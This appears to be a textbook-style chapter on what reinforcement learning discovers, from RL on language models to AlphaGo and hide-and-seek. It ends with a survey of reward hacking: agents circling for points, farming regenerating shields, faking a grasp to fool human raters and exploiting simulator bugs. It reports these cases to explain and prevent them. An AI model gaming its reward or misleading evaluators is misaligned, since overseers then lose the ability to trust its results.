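A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it already produced occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

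Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The untrained model, usually called the base model, solves the easy problem in 50 percent of attempts and the hard one in 2 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easy problem in 95 percent of attempts and never solves the hard one. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
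| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. They compared models of roughly 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version. In one of their own training runs, the score with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

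With so many attempts, a model could get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the models rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. The results were similar for programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

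Reduced variety explains part of the effect. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, it did slightly better with many attempts but still fell behind the base model. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Six learning rules, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Training a model to imitate answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its score above the base model's at every number of attempts, so the smaller model could learn solutions it hadn't produced before.

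Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent but doesn't create new ones. They have strong evidence that existing solutions become more frequent. Their experiments don't fully support the claim that no new ones appear, because they covered only fairly small models and left open what longer training would achieve. They didn't test R1-Zero, but Guo and colleagues partly agree with them, describing pretrained models as having a large potential that reinforcement learning unlocks.

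The main counter-evidence comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from diverging from a reference policy, and periodically reset that policy so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The gains depended on the task and were largest where the base model had been weak.

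*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) responds in its title to Yue and colleagues. A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. It could help because the model learns nothing from a group of entirely wrong answers, but practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a hard one until some groups contain a correct answer. The Generals.io agent benefited in the same way from starting with the two generals close together.

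Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on other problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model succeeds about 35 percent of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but the whole solution would be new to anyone using it. In principle, then, reinforcement learning can produce new solutions by combining familiar steps. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the usual short training on standard maths and programming problems seldom does this.

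### Finishing Minecraft by writing programs

In October 2026, Google researchers reported that four agents running on the company's language model Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, the agents started in a random world without assigned roles or a strategy. They divided the work themselves, with one making tools while another gathered food. Over the 27.23-hour run, they wrote and ran 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 messages and died 605 times. The researchers believe no AI agents had completed the game on their own before.

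These agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a program give commands such as digging up a block or crafting an item. Baker and colleagues' agent had to move a mouse and press keys 20 times a second. One Mineflayer command can replace the 60 attack actions needed to collect a log. Each agent wrote a program about every two and a half minutes on average, so it had far fewer decisions to make between the start of the game and the dragon.

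The Gemini agents also learned differently. When Baker and colleagues' agent earned a reward, the training software adjusted the agent's weights, so the new habit carried over to later episodes. The Gemini agents passed on lessons through chat and a shared memory, and could respond to a failure by writing a different program. Engadget describes no reward for game items and no change to the model's weights during play. Without the stored notes and programs, the agents would presumably start their next game no better than before.

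Most of what the agents needed probably came from earlier training. Their training text is likely to include Minecraft guides and examples of Mineflayer code, so they didn't have to discover through rewards that iron requires a furnace. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed, since developers commonly use it to make language models better at programming. The run is evidence that a pretrained model can carry out a very long plan in a thoroughly documented game. It provides little evidence of how such a model would do in a game nobody has written about, which is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 measures, and one completed run doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.

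## How new strategies arise during training

The Gemini agents that finished Minecraft had probably learned from written guides to the game. An agent that starts from random weights has no guide, and it gets no specific reward for tunnels, shelters or openings. It can still discover them because training reinforces whatever actions happen to lead to reward, and later discoveries build on earlier ones.

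### From a lucky variation to a habit

A new strategy typically develops in four steps, which can repeat many times:

1. The agent does something slightly unusual, perhaps because its policy is partly random, and earns more than expected.
2. The learning rule raises the action's probability or its Q-value, so the agent comes to choose it more often.
3. The action also becomes more likely in similar situations, because they share the network's weights.
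4. The agent now reaches situations it rarely saw before, where further variations pay.

The last step lets small changes add up. Suppose a strategy has three parts, each useful only after the one before, and the agent tries each part by chance one time in a hundred. It would complete all three once in a million episodes. But if the first part brings a reward on its own, training might raise its probability to 90 percent. The second part then follows in 0.9 percent of episodes instead of 0.01 percent. Once training raises the second part's probability to 90 percent too, the agent completes the whole strategy in about 0.8 percent of episodes. Dharna and colleagues quote an interview in which David Silver describes self-play as stacking "micro discoveries" millions of times.

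This works only if the early parts earn rewards on their own. If the reward comes only after the third part, the agent again succeeds just once in a million attempts. Training can also reinforce an action that happened to come before a reward, as with the agents that ran to a corner to wait for their banker.

### The tunnel in Breakout

DQN's best-known strategy in Breakout was to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall. The ball then went through the gap and bounced around behind the wall, knocking out bricks. Kumaran and Hassabis reported this behaviour in the trained agent and called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". They didn't trace how the agent had learned it, so the following account is an inference from the learning rule.

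At some point the ball probably broke through by accident, after enough hits had landed in the same column. A run of rewards followed, far closer together than usual. Say that in ordinary play the ball breaks one brick every 30 decisions, and that behind the wall it breaks ten bricks, three decisions apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary play is worth

$$0.99^{30} + 0.99^{60} + \dots \approx 2.8$$

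The ten quick bricks are worth 8.5, and the ordinary play that follows adds 2.1, for a total of 10.6. Q-learning would therefore have raised the value estimates for actions that sent the ball into a finished gap.

These higher values would then have spread backwards, as they do in the corridor. A ball about to enter the gap is worth 7.8 more than one in ordinary play. One trip of the ball earlier, the difference is 5.7, and six trips earlier it is still 1.3. So the agent had some reason to aim at a column it had barely started on, but much less than when the column was nearly open. It probably learned first to use a gap, then to finish one, and finally to start one.

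The agent also gave up no reward by digging, because a brick in the chosen column earned the same reward as any other. The upper rows score more points in the real game, but clipping had removed that difference, so the agent must have favored the tunnel because it brought rewards faster. The network could apply what it learned to many arrangements of bricks, since a half-dug column at the edge looks much the same whatever remains of the rest of the wall.

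An agent can learn only a limited amount from Breakout because the wall doesn't adapt to its strategy. An opponent that learns can make an old strategy stop working, and the agent then has to find another.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. An autocurriculum is a series of increasingly difficult tasks that competing agents create for one another.

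Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contained random rooms and walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents saw other agents and objects only in a cone in front of them, and only when nothing blocked their view.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders received 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area received a penalty of 10. The agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

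A hiding team that stayed out of sight for the whole game therefore collected a total reward of 144 before discounting, and a team that was always in view lost 144. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away kept 82 percent of its size. This slow discounting mattered because the hiders had to prepare their defences before they could earn any reward.

All the agents shared one network and learned with PPO by self-play. They went through six phases:

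| Phase | Team that changed | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders run away and seekers follow | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
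| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing at almost 390 million games.

Each change made a different behaviour worth learning. While the hiders still ran about in the open, a seeker gained little by climbing a ramp. Once the hiders stayed in forts, a seeker that happened to get over the wall earned 1 for every remaining step instead of losing 1. The hiders then lost points whenever they left a ramp within reach, so they scored better by moving it away.

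Box surfing took the longest to emerge, appearing about 270 million games after the previous strategy. This was probably because seekers got little or no reward until they had brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed it and steered it. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final phase.

The hiders also learned to divide the work. They often brought separate boxes to the same building site. During preparation, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. But the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, so a new counter-strategy doesn't necessarily raise the score. The reward probably fell because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box.

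### Whether competition drove the sequence

To test whether curiosity alone would produce similar behaviour, the researchers removed the hide-and-seek reward and trained agents on novelty bonuses. With a count-based bonus based only on the boxes' floor positions, an agent learned to move around and push boxes a lot. When the count also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them less. When the count included everything the agents could observe, box movement fell much further. RND did slightly better than counting there. According to OpenAI, the novelty-seeking agents moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion" and didn't build shelters.

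Without an opponent, people had to choose which kinds of novelty mattered, and even a good choice led agents to push objects rather than build with them. This is good evidence that the game directed the agents' use of objects, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an improving opponent, because the comparison also changed the reward. A more direct test would train seekers against hiders frozen at the running stage and check whether the seekers ever learn to use ramps. The paper reports no such test, though the rewards and the order of the phases make competition a convincing explanation.

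Competition wasn't enough by itself. In further experiments, the researchers varied how much changed from game to game:

| Team size | Boxes | Starting places | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
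| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In an arena without walls, two competing agents stopped making progress early in training. With random starting places, the hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. Walls may help because a hider in a room can make a shelter by blocking a doorway with one or two boxes, so its first attempts are more likely to succeed.

The scale of training and the information given to the critic also mattered. In the test that measured this, the standard setup took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Training with a quarter of the usual batch size never reached it. Agents whose critic received only what the agents could see also failed to reach it, at least with the same amount of computing. The usual critic received information about the whole arena during training, which presumably made it easier to predict when a hidden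 seeker was about to find the fort.

Changing the rules led to other strategies. In one variant, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders had to protect it. During the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance. When they finished, the third quickly grabbed a box to build the trap, leaving its teammates room to get out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

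### Physics the designers hadn't planned

Box surfing worked because an agent's movement action applied a force to its body even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The agent could grab the box beneath it and move the box along with itself, which a person standing on a crate can't do.

Packt lists other exploits that the researchers found:

- Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area.
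- Hiders used faults in the way the simulator handled contact between objects to remove the ramps from the arena.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

These behaviours came from the same process as the forts. When a chance movement gave an agent a better view or hiding place, PPO made that movement more likely. Like the boat that circled for bonuses, the agents had no information about which ways of earning reward the designers would approve of. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment allowed some of the strategies.

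### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to use it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

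Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that the program gave a human player a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. This estimate didn't measure how likely the move was to work. AlphaGo used one network, trained first on human games, to suggest moves and another, trained on self-play, to predict the winner. Its search combined the two, so it could choose a move that people almost never play if the positions after it looked good enough.

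The low probability was an obstacle. In the search formula that AlphaZero later used, with the constant set to 1, an untried move with that probability scores only 0.003 after 800 simulations. After a million, it scores 0.1, which is enough for the search to examine it if the alternatives seem to offer no better than an even chance of winning. AlphaGo's search differed somewhat, so these numbers only illustrate how much searching it can take before a program examines a move that humans rarely play.

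Move 37 differs from the Breakout tunnel. Self-play had taught AlphaGo to evaluate positions, and its search used those evaluations to find the move during the game, so AlphaGo didn't need to have learned that particular move as a habit.

### Corner patterns that came and went

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its training shows which human ideas an agent finds on its own. Go players study *joseki*, sequences of moves in the corners that experts consider fair to both sides. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* documents five common ones that appeared during the three-day training run. It also follows which corner sequence the program played most often at each stage:

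- After 10 hours, the favourite was a weak corner move.
- After 47 hours, it was the 3–3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner beneath an opponent's stone. Professionals commonly play this sequence too.
- Later, the program switched to a new variation of its own.

Silver says that during the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki people played and then dropped some of them, and he mentions one involving a knight's move pincer. The likely explanation is that, in self-play, a sequence wins while the program's copy answers it badly and becomes less useful as the copy learns better replies. If the program starts to play a new sequence more often, that doesn't prove the sequence is stronger, though, because self-play can also return to strategies it had dropped.

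The program's style changed too. After 3 hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. But it took longer than expected to learn ladders, according to The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught*. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and people learn this in their first lessons. Its late appearance fits the account of chance variations, since a ladder works only if the player gets a long series of moves right, while a person can understand the zigzag after a few steps and imagine the rest.

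Other programs also moved through phases. Leela Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* shows some of its corner moves becoming popular for a while and then fading. Facebook AI (2019) trained ELF OpenGo on 20 million games of self-play and tested how well it could predict professional players' moves. Its predictions stopped improving before a tenth of the training was over, but it kept getting stronger without its choices becoming more like those of professionals.

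### Germany as a naval power

An agent that learns from people can also depart from their habits. In the board game Diplomacy, all players move their armies and fleets simultaneously and depend on alliances. Meta's agent Diplodocus played a version called Gunboat, in which players can't talk and have to show their intentions through moves.

In Diplomacy, people playing Germany usually rely on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, told Dharna and colleagues that this was "extremely unintuitive", because fleets can't do much to defend Germany, and France could have attacked from the west. Most people playing France didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up all its home territory, took more defensible land elsewhere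 and later fought its way back.

Diplodocus learned from human games and then from self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta described the method in 2022. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose action $a$, $Q(a)$ is its expected return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

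Suppose people choose a fleet 1 percent of the time and an army 99 percent, and the fleet is worth 0.5 more than the army. The policy chooses the fleet 60 percent of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 2.7 percent when $\lambda$ is 0.5. Human data can therefore make an unusual move rarer without ruling it out, provided people play it occasionally and the gain is large enough.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. This is evidence that the agent plays well overall, but the scores don't show how much the German opening contributed. The opening also depended on French players misjudging it, and might do worse against people who had seen it before.

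Dharna and colleagues connect this style to the objective. An agent trained on expected return should prefer a plan that wins everything 60 percent of the time and nothing otherwise to one that always wins half. Experienced players often choose the safer plan. Zijlstra thinks he would probably score better on average with the German opening, but he doesn't play it because he hates the idea of throwing away a promising game.

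### What people learned from the agents

Zijlstra did adopt another of the agent's ideas. When under attack, he now heads for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia and puts less weight on protecting his home centres. Go players also copied particular sequences, much as backgammon players had changed their openings after TD-Gammon. Google DeepMind (2017) describes an AlphaGo variation that most players would have avoided because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best professionals, used it in a tournament game and won.

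Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for a wider effect in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in 2023. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a strong Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gives a 52 percent chance and the player's gives 49, the player has lost three percentage points. The comparisons required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

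Professionals' moves became significantly better by this measure after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that hadn't been played in the same situation in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. This fits the idea that programs encouraged people to leave traditional strategies. But the study compares periods and has no group of players without access to the programs. A program also judged the moves, so a player who memorised computer moves would score well even without understanding them. Results from real games are a separate check on whether one player has improved, but not on whether the whole profession has, because every win is another professional's loss.

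Lisa Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers. In their method, a concept is a direction in the space of those numbers that separates the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones.

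The researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker network had to get better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on examples of the concept, which showed that the concept could be taught. Second, the concept had to contain information that human games lacked. Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

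All four grandmasters did better the second time. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. The researchers called the human study preliminary, and because it had no comparison group, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a concept or got used to the puzzles. Unlike the Go study, it required players to apply what they had seen to unfamiliar positions.

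### Finding more than one good strategy

Training reinforces whichever strategy earns reward first, so it can also stop an agent from finding a better one. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues studied games in which standard policy-gradient training always led every player to the same inferior strategy, even with advanced exploration methods.

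In the stag hunt, a classic example, two hunters receive 4 each if they both go for a stag. A hunter who goes for a hare receives 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for a stag alone receives nothing. If the other hunter chooses at random, going for the stag earns 2 on average and going for the hare earns 3, so both hunters learn to hunt hares. The stag is the better choice only if the other hunter goes for it more than 75 percent of the time.

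The remedy was to train agents in versions of the game with randomly changed rewards. If a hare is worth only 1, hunting the stag is the better choice even when the partner hunts it only half the time, so both agents learn to cooperate. When they return to the original game, each has a partner that nearly always hunts the stag, so cooperating remains the better choice. Tang and colleagues used this approach to find several distinct strategies in grid games and in Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing smaller ones.

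In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind extended AlphaZero so that one network could play chess as several different players, with an extra input selecting the player. Training encouraged these players to behave differently from one another as well as to win. For each position, the software then picked the player whose search gave the most promising result.

The group solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. These included positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, in which one side has far more pieces but can't break through a blocked board. Any group has an advantage because it gets several attempts, but the diverse group also outperformed a more uniform one. Its members specialised in different openings, and choosing the best member for each opening added 50 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57 percent against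 the original AlphaZero. AlphaZero's usual training had evidently missed useful ideas, even though it already played better than any human.

### The argument over creativity

Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine calculating probabilities until he saw Move 37. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded. Silver agrees, as do Dharna and colleagues; they argue that reinforcement learning finds strategies that work and are new to experts. Dharna and colleagues also cite such strategies as evidence against the view that a trained model can only fill in gaps between its training examples.

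AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than AlphaGo's Move 37 that agents can discover strategies themselves. AlphaGo had learned from human games, so Move 37 may have been a recombination of human ideas. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and still found corner sequences that professionals already used, as well as others that they went on to study.

Programs like AlphaGo can find creative moves even though they only search within rules that people wrote. AlphaGo could only play legal moves, and its goal never changed, but the same is true of human Go players. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, and it helped him win. Few people would deny that his move was creative because the rules allowed it. AlphaGo also couldn't have found its moves by checking every possibility, since Go has around 10 to the power 170 positions. It had to learn to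 judge which few were worth examining.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a set of possibilities from changing the set, which settles part of the dispute. New openings, forts and naval strategies are exploration in her sense. Box surfing is harder to classify because the programmers didn't know their rules allowed it. But the seekers changed only what people knew about the environment, not its rules.

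Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, calls Move 37 a glimpse of what AI could do, but thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo couldn't have done this however long it trained, because its only outputs were moves on a Go board and predictions of who would win. Very few Go professionals have invented a great game either, though they are able to try.

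## Strategies that exploit the score or the simulator

AlphaGo's reward depended only on winning, which was what its developers wanted, and the software enforced every rule of Go. In other tasks, the reward often differs slightly from what the designers want, or the environment allows something they overlooked. Agents then discover loopholes the same way they discover tunnels and openings. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

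Dharna and colleagues distinguish two causes of these exploits. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing, so an agent can follow every rule of the task and score highly without doing what the designers wanted. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the task. The two causes are not always easy to separate. For example, a quirk of Minecraft created the phantom crafting table, but the reward code also counted it. The distinction still helps designers decide whether to change the reward or the environment.

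A reward function can score almost every strategy correctly and still lead an agent to a bad one. Suppose an agent could learn any of 1,000 strategies, and the reward function scores just one of them too highly. A designer who checks ten strategies at random has a 99 percent chance of missing it. But training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, so if the agent tries the overrated strategy, it may well settle on it.

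### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players, so the problem was obvious only from watching the boat.

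DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based, as in the circling calculation. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations and human feedback, but didn't report trying any. It also proposed inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent familiar with racing games that give a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly assume that leaving the road is never serious.

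*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles based on StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the other side. In most battles, learning from wins and losses alone is too hard, according to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The designers therefore rewarded damage to enemy units, with an extra 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing them all. The software scales the rewards so that a team can earn at most around 20 (*Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, 2024).

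The Protoss, one of the game's three races, have units with shields that recover over time, and agents also earned reward for damaging these shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let a unit's shields recover and then damage them again, even when they could have killed the unit.

Suppose the last enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it at once earns 150 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory, or 360 before scaling. If the agent first shoots down the shield and lets it recover, it earns an extra 50 points and collects the 360 later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of ten steps reduces the value of the 360 points by about 34, so the extra round is worthwhile. If the shield takes 15 steps or more to recover, the loss exceeds the 50 points gained. The designers patched the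 exploit, but Dharna and colleagues don't describe the patch. One possible patch would subtract a point for every shield point that recovers, so that a round of damage and recovery earns nothing overall.

People can also misjudge what they see. Christiano and his team used a reward learned from human comparisons to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Someone watching from that angle would rate a real grasp and a fake one the same. If, for example, the robot manages a real grasp in 5 percent of its attempts and a fake one in 90 percent, the fake earns reward 18 times as often. The team's fix, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, was to add visual cues that helped people judge depth.

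The same flawed score can lead agents to adopt opposite bad strategies. In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Learning agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Motif* that their score-trained agent instead rushed downwards before it was strong enough to survive. It also killed its own pet in 99.4 percent of games, because the kill earned points and the pet could no longer take kills from the agent.

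### Environments that permit something unintended

The StarCraft agents also found a loophole when the reward had no shaping. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the first experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought fairly well. The researchers changed the code at the boundary so that the program could no longer step in. (Box surfing in hide-and-seek was a similar case, in which the reward was fine but the simulator allowed an unexpected movement.)

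One NetHack agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. It received a reward of 50 when the software detected the Oracle next to it. Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward to help it explore. A language model compared pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens", and chose the better sign of progress. A network then learned this second reward from those choices, much as in the method based on human comparisons.

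The agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time according to the 2023 version of the paper, and 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But when the researchers inspected the agent's play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold, then stayed near another monster without attacking. Monsters keep changing their appearance to a hallucinating player, and the software counted the task as complete when one looked like the Oracle. If a monster takes one of 400 possible appearances at random every turn, the probability that it will look like the Oracle at least once in 300 turns is 53 percent.

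The fix was to count success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent could still find the real Oracle, but less often. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle never discovered the trick, probably because it didn't get good enough at surviving and fighting. The agent that also received the added reward learned those skills, then used them to exploit the original reward. The outcome also depended on the wording of the language model's instructions. Under a different wording with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

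A world model can contain loopholes that the real game doesn't have. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller for a version of the shooter Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the other side of a room. The reward was the number of steps the controller survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained a world model on them and had the controller practise only inside the model. In some practice episodes, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in the right way.

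The model was easy to exploit because it had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players seldom reach. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, so it could learn which movements disturbed the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to having access to a game engine's memory.

Their repair was to make the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. A common way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 10 percent, and at 1.3 it rises to 16 percent. At 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion. More randomness makes it harder for the controller to suppress fireballs reliably with a particular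 movement. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 episodes:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it didn't need a trick to survive. It learned nothing useful and did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The best controller came from a model that was harder than the real game. At 1.30, the model was probably too difficult to learn from well.

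### The same problem in evolutionary search

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the Doom controller with evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a network's weights and favours the changes that lead to higher scores. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied a simple form of this search to eight Atari games. In each round, the software made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and had each play one episode. It then moved the network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies. The best copy counted for about 8 percent of that average and the fiftieth for 0.02 percent. This method uses no Q-values or policy gradients, and it doesn't estimate which actions earned the points.

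Networks trained on Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, found two loopholes. Their reward was the game's ordinary score, without clipping. One network learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was right next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, replacing the one lost in the jump. The network then repeated this instead of completing the level. The strategy follows the game's rules, so the flaw was in the score used as the reward.

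Another network found a bug. It finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The network missed the bug and scored poorly in 22 of 30 test episodes, so it averaged only 263,242. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found both strategies by watching the networks play, and did not report a fix.

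Evolutionary search can exploit physical equipment too. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produces a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second, without the capacitors such circuits normally need to keep time. Some circuits scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output wasn't steady. These circuits were working as radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring rule checked the output for only two milliseconds, over which the signals were steady enough to score well.

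Reward hacking is therefore a problem for optimisation in general. Any method that keeps what scores well can exploit a flaw in the score, whether it adjusts the weights by gradient descent or changes them at random.

### Signs of a loophole

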